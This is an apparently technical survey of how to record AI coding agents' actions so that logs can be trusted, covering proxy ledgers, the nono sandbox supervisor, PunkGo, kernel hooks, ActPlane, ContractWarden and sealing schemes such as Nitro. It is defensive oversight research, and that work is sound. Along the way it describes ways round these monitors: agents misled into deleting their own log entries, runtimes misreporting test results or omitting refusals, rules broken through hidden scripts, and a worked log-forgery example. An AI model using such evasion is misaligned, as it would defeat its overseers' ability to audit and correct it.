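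The comparison of the ledger with the record has to be mechanical. Examiners given both named the fault no more often than with the record alone, and in the disguised test failures the ledger sometimes misled them. In the two runs where the fault was still there, Claude correctly said so from the record alone, but said the agent had fixed it when given the ledger as well.

### What the ledger misses and what it assumes

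The comparison ignores the prompts that a runtime writes because no outside source exists for them, so an attacker who knows this can put false text there. The ledger has only the exit code for a run's final tool output, and one of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was a rewrite of that output. More generally, the machine-side records show that a test process failed but not what it printed. As the researchers stored it, the ledger is 2.78 times the size of the records it checks. The tasks were short and a single operator ran them all, so nobody yet knows how well the exemptions would work over weeks of ordinary use.

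The method assumes that the runtime can't write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. In the first experiments, the sandbox did not enforce this. Both writers used the same database account, and the runtime inherited the connection details, so it could have inserted rows in the machine-side writer's name. None of the five runtimes did, but a compromised one might. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the writers separate accounts. They also put the runtime in a network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes an isolated view of the network, with the proxy as the only way out. In 84 runs, no connection bypassed the proxy.

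The database owner can still remove the protection and rewrite the table. To check the operator, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check covers only the model's traffic and requires the provider to keep copies. For cline and opencode, the provider returned about three quarters of the calls.

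### nono: a supervisor outside the sandbox

While the study's sandbox was a research set-up, nolabs-ai's *nono* is an open-source program that people can install to run Claude Code, Codex and other agents in a sandbox. It has not yet reached version 1.0. Some of its developers previously built Sigstore, a service for signing software.

In a supervised run, the developer starts nono as an ordinary process. Nono then starts the agent inside a sandbox and stays outside it as the supervisor. The kernel enforces the sandbox through Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, which both restrict what a process can do. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that the limits last for the life of the process, so a compromised runtime can't lift them. Under the standard profile for opencode, for example, the agent can read and write the current directory but can't see the developer's SSH keys or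 the rest of the disk. On Linux, the kernel can also stop a request that exceeds these limits and pass it to the supervisor, which grants or refuses it.

The supervisor writes the log. According to the source code of its recorder, *nono-cli 0.61.2*, it adds an entry when a session starts, recording the agent's command with sensitive arguments removed. It also adds entries for decisions about what the agent may access, and one with the exit code when the session ends. The recorder numbers the entries and keeps the hashes needed to chain them and build a tree.

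As long as the log is outside the directories the agent may write to, neither a misled model nor a compromised runtime can edit it. They can't keep a refusal out of the log either, because the runtime doesn't write the entry. The chat messages that made OpenClaw delete its own log entries might well persuade the agent here too, but the kernel would refuse the system call to delete the file.

However, a log of decisions doesn't record their effects. An entry showing that the agent was granted access to a folder doesn't show which files it changed. The agent may even have deleted half the project in a session that ended with exit code 0, since it is allowed to work in the current directory. nono can also save snapshots of the files, which show what changed between two points in time but may miss a file that the agent created and deleted in between.

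nono can learn more when the agent uses outside tools. It can start a tool such as git or GitHub's command-line client in a sandbox of its own, with separate permissions. In the project's example, the agent may use the GitHub client to list and view issues, the client gets its access token through a proxy, and the proxy allows only read requests to the issues pages. The agent can't start the tool except through nono, which therefore sees the actual command rather than the runtime's description of it. A record made at this point is worth more than the runtime's own entry for the same call. But it covers only the tools for which somebody has written a policy, and a test runner that the agent starts from the shell may not be among them.

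If auditing is switched on, the Linux kernel by default also logs the requests that Landlock denies to a sandboxed program, according to the official documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026). Whoever sets up the sandbox can silence some of these messages. An auditor could compare the kernel's denials with nono's log, just as Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the runtime's record. But neither source would record most of what the agent was allowed to do, and damaging actions are often ones the agent had permission to take.

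### PunkGo: a recorder that relies on reports

PunkGo, the system that *Right to History* presents, is also a separate user-space process, but it doesn't confine the agent or watch what it does. The agent submits each action to it. An action observes, creates, changes ("mutates") or executes something, and PunkGo handles it in seven steps:

1. *Validate*: check that the agent exists and may perform this kind of action on this target.
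2. *Quote*: calculate the cost in "energy", a budget that keeps one agent from flooding the log. A change costs 15 units, and an execution costs 25 plus a charge for the size of its output.
3. *Reserve*: set that amount aside, or refuse the action if the agent has too little left.
4. *Validate payload*: check that the submitted details are complete and in the right format.
5. *Settle*: deduct the cost.
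6. *Append*: write the entry to the log and add it to the Merkle tree.
7. *Receipt*: return the entry's identifier, its position in the log and its hash.

The owner can also require human approval for certain actions. PunkGo then stops at the first step and logs a request for approval. If the person agrees, the action goes through the seven steps again. If the person rejects it, the agent loses a fifth of the reserved energy, so repeatedly asking the owner uses up its energy.

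On a desktop computer with a recent Intel processor, PunkGo's median time per action was 0.7 milliseconds for observing and about 1.3 milliseconds for the other three kinds. It handled about 400 actions a second. That's plenty for tool calls, since a personal agent makes perhaps a few thousand a day, but far too slow for system calls. A test run that makes 40,000 system calls would need 100 seconds for logging alone.

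The tree is also slower than it needs to be. The proofs are short, but PunkGo loads every stored hash before it computes a proof. At 10,000 entries this takes 19 milliseconds. Each new entry triggers the same loading, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The fault is in the implementation, and better storage code could fix it.

The larger weakness is that PunkGo relies on the agent to report its own actions. The agent runs each command outside PunkGo and then submits a hash of the input, a hash of the output and the exit code. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format but not that they refer to any actual data. A compromised runtime can report exit code 0 for a command that failed, or omit the report so that no entry exists. The paper outlines a proof that the log is complete, but the proof covers only actions that the agent submits, PunkGo permits and the budget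 allows.

*Right to History* defends this design by comparing it to Certificate Transparency, whose logs also record certificates without guaranteeing that their contents are accurate. But Certificate Transparency has two safeguards that PunkGo lacks. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, whereas an unlogged shell command still runs. Website owners can also search the public logs for certificates they never requested, but nobody is in a similar position to notice that an agent's reported test run never happened.

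PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of the log. In one test it received 20 actions and logged the 15 it permitted, but not the five attempts to change protected targets. The paper calls this a deliberate trade-off and argues that each attempt uses energy, which limits how long an agent can probe for weaknesses. But PunkGo refuses a forbidden action at the first of its seven steps and deducts energy only at the fifth, so a refused attempt seems to use none. The omission matters because a series of refusals is often the first sign that someone has misled the model.

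This is worse for commands, because a command has to finish before the agent can submit its exit code. If PunkGo refuses the submission because the budget has run out, the command has already had its effects but isn't recorded in the log. Human approval has the same problem, since the owner may be approving something that has already happened. To avoid this, the runtime would have to wait for permission before acting, which a compromised runtime won't do.

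PunkGo's guarantees do not hold against attackers with root access. The paper suggests running PunkGo inside protected hardware to defend against them, and tracing system calls to check agents' claims against what happened, but leaves both for future work.

### What a separate process gains from the kernel

A recorder in its own process has its own memory, so a compromised runtime can't directly read its keys or change an entry before the recorder seals it. If the recorder learns of actions independently, the runtime can't omit or invent one without contradicting another account. This is a large improvement over the runtime's own log, and nono and the ledger in *Hearsay* both achieve it without changing the kernel.

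How much a separate recorder helps depends on how the kernel isolates it from the runtime. If both run under the developer's account with no sandbox between them, the runtime can rewrite the recorder's log. It can also stop the recorder, because Linux ordinarily lets a process end others run by the same user. On some systems, it can attach to the recorder as a debugger and read its memory. The recorder therefore needs its own user account, or the agent needs a sandbox.

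nono uses a sandbox, so its log is safe from the agent inside it but not necessarily from other programs that the developer runs outside it. If the agent writes a malicious build script into the project folder and the developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the script has the developer's full rights, which may include the right to edit the log. A recorder with its own account would survive this.

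These protections don't hold against root, and a kernel flaw that lets the agent escape its sandbox would also expose the recorder to the agent. An auditor who relies on a separate process therefore has to trust the kernel as well as the recorder.

The recorder also needs information from the kernel. A proxy sees the model's traffic, and a supervisor sees the requests it has to decide on. To log the files that a permitted test runner deletes or the processes it starts, a recorder has to rely on the runtime's reports or get the information from the kernel. Dai and colleagues used strace, which stops the traced program at its system calls and hands control to another user-space process each time. That was acceptable for runs of seven minutes. For an agent that works all day and starts thousands of processes, the usual approach is to collect these events inside the kernel.

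## How the kernel observes what an agent does

A recorder inside the kernel can log each event while the kernel handles the request, without strace's interruptions. It is also harder for a hostile program to block. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux allows a process only one tracer at a time, so a hostile program can keep strace from attaching.

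A compromised runtime can stop writing its own log, but it still needs the kernel to delete a folder, start a program or contact a server. However, the kernel's record covers everything only under *complete mediation*, another of Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor. Every operation in scope must pass through the monitor, and there must be no other way to produce the same effect.

An agent's action can be logged this way only if it needs the kernel and the kernel has a hook on the path it takes. Opening files, starting processes and using the network all need the kernel, but whether they pass through a hook depends on which hooks the recorder uses.

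### Actions that tool calls don't show

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor gains by working below the tool calls. The ActPlane system enforces rules such as "run the tests before committing" from inside the Linux kernel. For each of 38 rules taken from the instruction files of real software projects, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote five sequences of actions. Two obeyed the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script that the agent had written earlier, or a side file that looked harmless, for a total of 114 violations.

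ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. These three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed almost all the hidden ones. For example, a tool call that starts a build looks the same whether or not the build script also commits code.

Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that a language model had translated too narrowly. After one revision of those rules, detection rose to 95%, so the hooks themselves missed few violations. But the benchmark focuses on indirect violations, and the gap would be smaller for agents that mostly break rules openly.

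### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the test runner deletes a file called `results.db`. The request passes through these steps:

1. The test runner puts the file's name in its own memory and makes the system call.
2. The processor enters the kernel, and any hooks on system-call entry run.
3. The kernel copies the name into its own memory and finds the file.
4. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions.
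5. The kernel calls the security hook for deletions.
6. The file system removes the file.
7. The hooks on system-call exit run, and the kernel returns a result code.

The Linux *audit subsystem* saves a system call's number and arguments on entry, gathers details such as file paths while the call runs, and checks all of this against the administrator's rules on exit. If a rule matches, it writes a record that includes the result, the process and the user. It can therefore record both successful and failed deletions, but it can't block any call. Linux developers built it for targeted audits, and Houssel and colleagues rate its efficiency and coverage as only moderate for recording a whole machine continuously.

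*Tracepoints* are markers that developers placed at fixed points in the kernel's code, including system-call entry and exit and the start and end of processes. They add almost no overhead until someone attaches a program. The program receives the data of each event but can't block the operation. ActPlane uses tracepoints for its "kill" rules, which end the offending process after the operation has gone through.

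*Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks* run at step 5, just before the kernel acts. Security modules such as SELinux use them to allow or refuse an operation. Houssel and colleagues count 265 of these hooks in Linux 6.14, compared with 407 system calls. One hook often serves several calls that have the same effect, so a record made there shows which file a program opened but not which call it used.

The order of the steps affects what such a record contains. If ordinary permissions forbid a deletion, the kernel stops at step 4 and the security hook never runs. The kernel also stops at the first module that refuses, so a recorder registered last receives only operations that all the other modules allowed. Its log lists permitted actions but omits many failed attempts, which an investigator may want most. A permitted action can still fail at step 6, for example because of a disk fault, so an auditor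 needs a record from step 7 to know the outcome.

*eBPF* lets an administrator attach small programs to all these points except the audit subsystem's own. Before a program runs, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it isn't allowed to. *AgentSight* (2025) gives this check as a reason to use eBPF for watching agents in production. By default, only privileged users can load such programs. A program at a security hook can refuse an operation, while one at a tracepoint can only observe. eBPF programs can also attach to almost any function in the kernel, but those functions change between versions, so a kernel update may break the recorder.

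### What recording costs

Houssel and colleagues compared the attachment methods on a 24-core machine running Linux 6.1. Each test opened 50,000 network connections, created 50,000 files or started 50,000 processes. The eBPF programs recorded only a few basic facts about each event, such as the process and user. The table gives the extra processor time.

| Where the eBPF program attaches | Shows whether the kernel allowed it | Network | Files | Processes |
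|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint at system-call entry | No | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| LSM hook | Yes | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Function that calls the LSM hook, entry and exit, newer method | Yes | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| The same function, older method (kprobe) | Yes | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

The LSM hook has the lowest overhead because a single attachment captures both the request and the kernel's decision. Every other method needs a second attachment at the exit, which roughly doubles the work per event. The differences are only a few percentage points even in a test that does little besides create files, so coverage is a better reason than speed to choose a method.

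The study has no equally clean figure for the audit subsystem. SPADE, a research system that collects data through Linux audit, used 13.4% more processor time in a process test, but it also builds a graph of the events and lost over 90% of them.

The slowdown from kernel monitoring is less noticeable in an agent because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. With 32 rules active, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of 68 replayed tool actions and 6.5% to the time taken to compile the Linux kernel, a job that constantly starts processes and reads files.

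### Tying events to one agent

A busy machine runs hundreds of processes, so a record that one of them deleted `results.db` is of little use unless an auditor can connect that process to the agent.

Each record gives the process's number and its parent's, so a process can often be traced back through its ancestors to the agent. But if the agent's test runner leaves a server running in the background and then exits, the kernel assigns the server a new parent, and later records no longer link the server to the agent. Linux also reuses process numbers. A recorder therefore has to note each new process when it starts and keep its own record of which process started which.

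*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the agent's label to the kernel's data structure for a process instead of relying on process IDs. When a process starts a child, an eBPF program copies the label to the child, and the label stays if the child later runs a different program. The label disappears when the process ends, so a later process with the same ID starts without it.

A label doesn't cover anything a process did before the label was attached. ContractWarden, which limits what an agent can do to chosen files, therefore starts the agent's process in a blocked state. A privileged program checks that it has the right process, installs the rules and the label, and reads them back before letting the process run the agent's code. If any step fails, the agent doesn't start.

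*Control groups*, or cgroups, are a simpler way to connect processes to an agent. They are sets of processes that Linux uses mainly to allocate memory and processor time. A new process begins in its parent's group and stays there even after the parent exits. Common container software gives each container its own group, so an agent in a container already has one.

Since Linux 6.0, an eBPF program at an LSM hook can attach to a single control group and run only for processes in that group. Houssel and colleagues tested this with two identical containers, only one of which they wanted to record. In the process test, attaching the program to that container's control group added 0.45% overhead. Running the program for both containers and having it discard the unwanted events added 0.85%, and recording everything to sort later added 1.66%.

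Linux audit adds a login ID and a session number. The kernel sets both when a person logs in, and all later processes in that session inherit them, even after a switch to another account with sudo. They are good evidence of which person's session an action came from, but they can't distinguish two agents that a developer starts from the same login unless the developer gives each agent its own session.

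All these links are lost when the agent asks an existing service to do the work, as in the Docker case that Pirch and colleagues had to cover. A container started that way also gets its own control group. Scheduled jobs have the same problem. The recorder can log the agent's connection to the service, but someone has to write code to match that connection to the process that starts afterwards.

For most agents, a control group is the best way to define which processes the log covers, and process-start events show which process started which within that group.

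### Refusals recorded where the kernel makes them

When a security module refuses an operation, it can record the rule, the process and the file together. That record is better evidence than a runtime's later report that something failed.

Landlock, the Linux feature that nono uses for its sandbox, has produced such records since Linux 6.15, through a change submitted in *Landlock update for v6.15-rc1* (2025). In an example given by Salaün, a sandboxed shell that may write only to a temporary folder tries to overwrite the machine's list of user accounts. The core of the record reads:

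`domain=1a6fdc679 blockers=fs.write_file path="/etc/passwd"`

The domain number identifies the sandbox, and the "blockers" field shows which access right was missing. Accompanying records contain the system call and its error code, the process and its parent, the login ID and the command line. The shell was running as root, which could normally write to that file, so the refusal came from Landlock.

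Child processes inherit the domain, and the kernel doesn't reuse its number while the machine is running, so an auditor can also use the number to link refusals to one agent. When the kernel discards the domain, it writes a closing record with the total number of refusals. If that total is twelve and the log contains nine, the auditor knows that three are missing but can't tell whether a setting suppressed them or the log lost them.

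Settings are a likely explanation because, by default, Landlock logs refusals to the program that set up the sandbox only until that program runs another in its place. In a sample from *Landlock Trace Events* (Salaün, 2026), a small launcher restricts itself and then turns into the program `cat`. The kernel refuses to let `cat` read a file but would not log the refusal by default. Many agent sandboxes start the runtime this way, and nearly everything the agent does from the shell involves starting another program. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to switch on logging for these programs explicitly.

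The Linux kernel documentation (2026) also describes a flag that keeps refusals for particular files out of the log. The kernel itself neither logs nor counts some refusals that occur when a program is only testing whether it would have permission.

Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, submitted a set of tracepoints that avoid most of these gaps. They report refusals regardless of the audit settings, though they also skip the permission tests. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, so few machines are likely to have it yet. The tracepoints can also report each rule the kernel evaluates, including for requests it grants. Salaün recommends that option only for brief debugging, because it produces events at a very high rate on a busy machine.

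### ContractWarden's contracts and tests

Unlike Landlock's rules, ContractWarden's depend on what a program has done before. A person marks each file and folder on a list as allowed, denied or "no egress". An agent may read a no-egress file, but after that it can't send anything over the network. The restriction also passes to its child processes, to files it writes and to programs that later read those files. A language model may suggest the markings, but a person has to confirm each one.

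The kernel makes these decisions at LSM hooks for opening, creating, shortening, renaming and deleting files, and for creating network sockets, connecting them and sending data through them. It checks sends as well as connections because an agent might open a connection first and read the restricted file afterwards.

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests and ran each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. In one test, a program sends data successfully, reads a no-egress file, and then fails to send over the same connection. In another, one program copies restricted data to a file, and a second program that reads the copy loses its network access. A third confirms a design limit: the rules on a folder reach 31 levels down but not 32.

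The researchers judged the runs by the system calls' return values and by what had changed on the machine. This is the right way to test enforcement, but the 570 passes don't show that every refusal was recorded accurately. ContractWarden writes its records to a 256 KB buffer, separately from the decision, so a full buffer can lose the record of a refusal but can't turn the refusal into a permission. ContractWarden counts lost records and had none in these tests.

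Cui and colleagues also ran each test once on ActPlane. It passed nine and failed three, and the other seven were partly met, unsupported or not comparable. The tests come from ContractWarden's own threat model, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the two systems. In one test, ActPlane refused to let a program create a file, but an empty file had already appeared, so an auditor who reads "refused" in a log can't assume that nothing on the disk changed.

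On a physical machine, ContractWarden slowed a file-reading benchmark by 36% to 62%, and ActPlane slowed it by 137% to 179%. These figures are far higher than ActPlane's 1.9%, but the benchmark only opens, reads and closes files. In a separate breakdown of the overhead, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond to each open-read-close cycle. At that rate, a test run that opens 40,000 files would take about a hundredth of a second longer. Cui and colleagues haven't measured a realistic agent workload.

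### What the hooks miss

An operation can reach the kernel without triggering the hook a recorder uses. Linux's io_uring interface, for example, lets a program place requests in a queue it shares with the kernel, so they don't each need a system call. A recorder attached only to the ordinary system calls misses the individual requests, but the security hook for opening files still runs when a request opens a file. Linux 7.0 added a way to filter these operations (LWN, 2026).

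The security hooks have gaps too. Georget and colleagues traced the paths through Linux 4.3 and found no hook for some pipe transfers, for repeated messages on a socket and for some shared memory operations. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. Houssel and colleagues examined eight research systems that record activity from the kernel and found that none had checked whether its own hooks were sufficient, so most recorders assume complete mediation without demonstrating it.

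A record can also name the wrong object. At system-call entry, the file's name is still in the program's memory, and the program can change it after it is logged but before the kernel copies it. The log then contains a harmless name while the kernel opens a different file. According to Houssel and colleagues, 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one argument stored in the program's memory. The argument identifies a file in 96 of these calls and a network address in eight. Security hooks resist this attack because they run after the kernel has made its copy.

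This is a problem for *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that an agent will eventually turn malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks. ClawLess translates formal rules about reading, writing and running files into checks on system calls, which it makes with eBPF at system-call entry, where names can still change. It also runs the agent on gVisor, a user-space program that does most of a kernel's work for the software running on it. Since a tracepoint can't refuse a call, the refusals presumably come from gVisor, which could repeat the check on its own copy of the name. The paper reports no measurements, so it is unclear how well the combination works or how much overhead it adds.

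The kernel also can't observe computation inside a single process, so a test runner could change three failures to passes in memory before it writes its report. Rules that look for a program's name can miss a different program that does the same job. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom-built Git client would escape a rule about running `git`, although its file writes and network connections would still reach the hooks.

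Programs usually encrypt network traffic before they pass it to the kernel. A kernel hook on send operations therefore records the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not whether the agent sent a bug report or a list of passwords. *AgentSight* intercepts some of this text before encryption. ContractWarden and ActPlane provide less precise evidence, using labels that show whether the sending process had earlier read a sensitive file. These labels can flag harmless traffic, since a process may read a password file and then send something unrelated.

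The kernel also can't observe what happens beyond the network connection. If an agent deletes a repository on a hosting service, the local kernel records an encrypted exchange with that service, much like the one for listing the repositories. Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 and missed 28. Some of the missed cases were harmful chat messages or harmful text in an otherwise ordinary file. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside one. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these changes but no hook where they took place, and only the service could have recorded them directly.

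## Sealing records inside the kernel before user space can touch them

When a kernel hook runs, it creates a record in kernel memory. An ordinary audit system queues the record until a user-space program collects it and writes it to disk. Any hashing or tagging happens at that point. Until then the record is plain data, and an intruder who becomes root quickly enough can change or remove it without breaking any seal.

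The tamper window is the time between an action and the moment its record is sealed or out of an attacker's reach. Linux leaves this window open because programs would run very slowly if they had to wait at every system call for a record to reach the disk.

### How long records wait

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that records spend 25 to 250 milliseconds in the Linux kernel's buffer before a user-space logger can protect them with its changing keys.

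An intruder can disable logging within milliseconds. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar examined working exploits for 15 recent flaws that let an ordinary Linux user become root. With the three fastest, the attacker became root and stopped the logger within 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds.

They also measured how far the log file lagged behind events. On a busy machine, the lag was between 1 and 10 seconds for auditd and for sysdig, a tool that traces system calls. For eAudit, an eBPF recorder from Sekar's group, it was about 75 milliseconds. On an idle machine, auditd and sysdig lagged less, but eAudit's median lag grew to about 7 seconds, and its worst cases approached 100 seconds. eAudit keeps a separate cache of records for each processor core, and only that core checks the cache, so records wait until the core has something to do. A computer that runs a single coding agent is probably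 often idle while the agent waits for the model.

One remedy is to move each record off the machine sooner. The other is to have the kernel seal it before it enters the queue. An intruder can still delete a sealed record, but the auditor will notice.

### KennyLoggings: a tag for every record

Paccagnella and colleagues chose to seal. Their system, KennyLoggings, changes the order of work inside the kernel:

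1. The kernel carries out the system call.
2. It creates the record.
3. It computes a tag and appends it to the record.
4. It puts the tagged record in the queue.

KennyLoggings provides a property called synchronous integrity, meaning that a record becomes tamper-evident as the kernel creates it. An intruder who becomes root a few milliseconds later finds the record still in the queue, but the key that tagged it is gone. As in Bellare and Yee's scheme, the kernel hashes each key to get the next one and erases the old one. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and refills the supply when it has used half of them.

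Tagging adds 340 nanoseconds per record, or about 14 milliseconds for a test run that makes 40,000 system calls. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports a total overhead of 8% to 11% on workloads that produce many records. But all processor cores share one sequence of keys, so they have to take turns. In a test that only read single bytes, the added delay rose from about 20% to 48% as the number of threads grew towards eight.

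*Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, lists further weaknesses in KennyLoggings. The stored keys take up 3.2 MB of kernel memory, a large target for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. The tags add about 5% to the size of the log. Hoang, Wu and Yuan also found a flaw that prevents Bellare and Yee's security proof from applying to KennyLoggings, so that proof had not established the system's security as its designers claimed. The flaw doesn't break the system, since a different proof is possible.

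Truncation also works against KennyLoggings because each record carries its own tag. The auditor can guard against it by asking the machine to tag a known message just before each audit, since an intruder can't add a valid record to a shortened log.

### QuickLog2: a tag for the whole batch

Hoang and colleagues first built QuickLog, which replaces the algorithms in KennyLoggings with AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Many processors have special instructions for AES, and NIST has approved it for US government use, unlike the two algorithms in KennyLoggings. However, AES requires setup for each new key, and a forward-secure logger changes its key with every record. QuickLog therefore runs AES with one fixed, publicly known key and mixes the secret key into the data before and after running AES. Tagging a 256-byte record takes about as long as in KennyLoggings, but checking it takes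 73 nanoseconds instead of 529.

QuickLog2 stores one running tag for the whole batch instead of a separate tag for each record. It combines each new tag with the running tag by xor, which compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Ma and Tsudik's logger also kept a running value, but updated it with a hash. An xor takes almost no time and lets the auditor compute the individual tags in parallel.

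XOR gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, so in designs that use the same key for several records, an attacker could swap two of those records without changing the running tag. QuickLog2 prevents this by using a different key for each position in the log. Sealing a 256-byte record takes 205 nanoseconds. The single running tag prevents truncation, as in Ma and Tsudik's design. However, if one record in a million has changed, the auditor can tell that the batch is wrong but not which record changed.

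Both systems slow down badly under heavy load. Mishra and Sekar tested them with a simulated mail server, a web server and a database on a 12-core desktop processor. The overhead averaged 500% or more with one core's worth of work and reached about 3,000% with eight times as much. Over the same range, the overhead of Auditd, on which both systems build, rose from about 40% to 350%. The original studies reported around 10%, but they used lighter workloads. In one of QuickLog2's tests, for example, the database produced 4,000 events a second, whereas Mishra and Sekar's produced hundreds of thousands. Mishra and Sekar have a competing system, but they got similarly low figures with the original workloads, so the difference seems to come from the load.

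Both designs also require the administrator to compile a modified kernel. KennyLoggings is available for one Linux version from 2018, and QuickLog2 for an older one.

### How Nitro seals a record

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which seals records in eBPF programs and so runs on an unmodified kernel. Hoang, who led the work on QuickLog2, helped design Nitro.

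Before logging starts, the auditor picks a random key `K` and a random secret `S`, called the state. The auditor keeps a copy of both and installs them on the machine with a running tag `T` of zero. Nitro then handles each record `M` as follows:

```
T  = T xor MAC(K, M)      seal the record
S' = F(S, 0)              compute the next state
K' = F(S, 1)              compute the next key
X  = F(S, 2)              compute a mask, if storing a tag
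store T xor X             occasionally: save the encrypted tag
K, S = K', S'             overwrite the old key and state
```

`F` is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know `S`. Its inputs 0, 1 and 2 produce three unrelated values. Nobody can compute the old state from the new one, so erasing `S` also makes the earlier keys and masks unrecoverable.

The stored tags are a compromise between the two older designs. They help an auditor find where an alteration begins, which QuickLog2 can't do, but take up less space than a tag on every record. The mask `X` keeps an intruder from using a stored tag to truncate the log.

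### Five records, with root gained after the third

Suppose hostile code in a test suite exploits a kernel flaw. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, but this example uses two hexadecimal digits so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

| Record | Action | Its own tag | Running tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shell starts the test runner | 5A | 5A |
| 2 | The test runner opens a file of passwords | C3 | 99 |
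| 3 | The test runner starts the exploit | 1F | 86 |
| 4 | The attacker, now root, connects to a server | – | – |
| 5 | The attacker deletes the exploit | – | – |

After record 2, Nitro encrypted the tag 99 by xoring it with the mask 2D and stored the result, B4. When the attacker becomes root after record 3, they find the running tag 86, the key and state for record 4, the first three records and the stored value B4. They don't find the earlier keys, the earlier states or the mask.

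| What the attacker gives the auditor | Result |
|---|---|
| Record 2 changed to name a harmless file | Detected, because the new text needs a tag made with the erased key for record 2 |
| Records 2 and 3 swapped | Detected, because each position has its own key |
| Record 3 deleted | Detected, because the log now needs the running tag 99, and the attacker has only 86 and B4 |
| Records 1 to 3 unchanged, with nothing after them | Accepted |
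| Records 1 to 3 unchanged, then two invented records | Accepted |

The attacker forges record 4 by writing that the test runner saved a report and tagging the text with the key they found. If that tag is 70, the running tag becomes 86 xor 70, which is F6. They then derive the next key from the state and write a fifth record in which the test runner exits normally. If its tag is 0B, the running tag becomes FD. The auditor repeats the calculation, also gets FD and accepts all five records, even though they omit the connection to the server and the deletion.

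The auditor still has record 3 and may recognise the exploit, but nothing in the tags shows where the genuine records end.

If the attacker changes record 3 instead, the final tag won't match, but the auditor can recompute the encrypted tag after record 2, get B4, and conclude that the first two records are genuine. However, a root attacker can also delete B4 from the disk. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recovering unaltered records is mainly useful if Nitro writes to storage that nobody can overwrite, such as HardLog's audit device.

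### The forward-authenticity game

Cryptographers define security claims like these as a game between an attacker and the system. Zhao and colleagues call their property forward authenticity, and their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses the records `M_1` to `M_q`. This is generous, since a real attacker has much less influence over what the kernel logs.
2. The system picks a random key and state and seals the records, with an encrypted tag after each one.
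3. The attacker receives the current key, the current state, the running tag and all the encrypted tags.
4. The attacker presents a log `M'_1` to `M'_r` with a final tag `T'`.

The attacker wins if the log has lost or changed any of the first `q` records and the auditor still accepts it:

```
Adv(A) = Pr[ (r < q  or  (M'_1,…,M'_q) ≠ (M_1,…,M_q))
             and  T' = Tag(M'_1,…,M'_r) ]
```

`Adv(A)` is the probability that attacker `A` wins, and `Tag` is what the auditor calculates from the starting key and state. Adding invented records after `M_q` doesn't count as a win, which matches the fifth case in the example. An attacker can always win this game against KennyLoggings by presenting the first few records with their stored tag.

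For Nitro, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit, which combines two results in their paper:

```
Adv(A) ≤ Adv_F + Adv_MAC + 1/2^t
```

The first two terms measure how well anyone can distinguish the outputs of `F` and of the tagging function from random values. The last term is the chance of guessing a tag of `t` bits. With 64-bit tags that is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so an attacker would in practice have to break one of the two functions.

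The proof seems not to cover empty logs. An empty log has the starting tag, zero, which anyone can supply, so the claim can hold only for logs with at least one record. Nitro keeps a separate log for each processor core, so an auditor might take an empty log to mean that the core had been idle, even on a machine that has been running for a week. Sealing a start-up record on every core, and requiring that record at each audit, would let the auditor detect an emptied log.

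### One signer for each core

In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, all cores share one key, so they have to take turns sealing records. Nitro gives each core its own key, state and running tag, and each core seals only the records it produces. On the 36-core test machine, Nitro's keys and states take up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB for KennyLoggings.

The sealing code also has to pass the kernel's checks on eBPF programs. It can't use loops of unpredictable length, much memory, or the processor's AES instructions. Without those instructions, AES is slow, and its tables may not fit in the available memory. SipHash, which KennyLoggings uses for tags, produces only 64 bits, too few for the 128-bit keys that Nitro derives. Nitro therefore uses Chaskey, an ISO-standard algorithm that produces 128 bits and runs about eight times as fast as AES does without hardware support. The switch loses one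 advantage of QuickLog, which used AES partly so that government agencies could use the system.

Chaskey processes data in blocks of 128 bits. Nitro first takes the fixed-length part of the record, such as the call's number and the process ID, pads it to a whole number of blocks, and seals it. For the variable-length part, such as a file name, it runs a loop with a fixed number of rounds, enough for the longest record. It seals each block while it assembles the record, so it doesn't have to read the record back from memory. Compact encoding also helps, since Nitro's records averaged 24 bytes in the simulated mail server, compared with 850 for auditd's.

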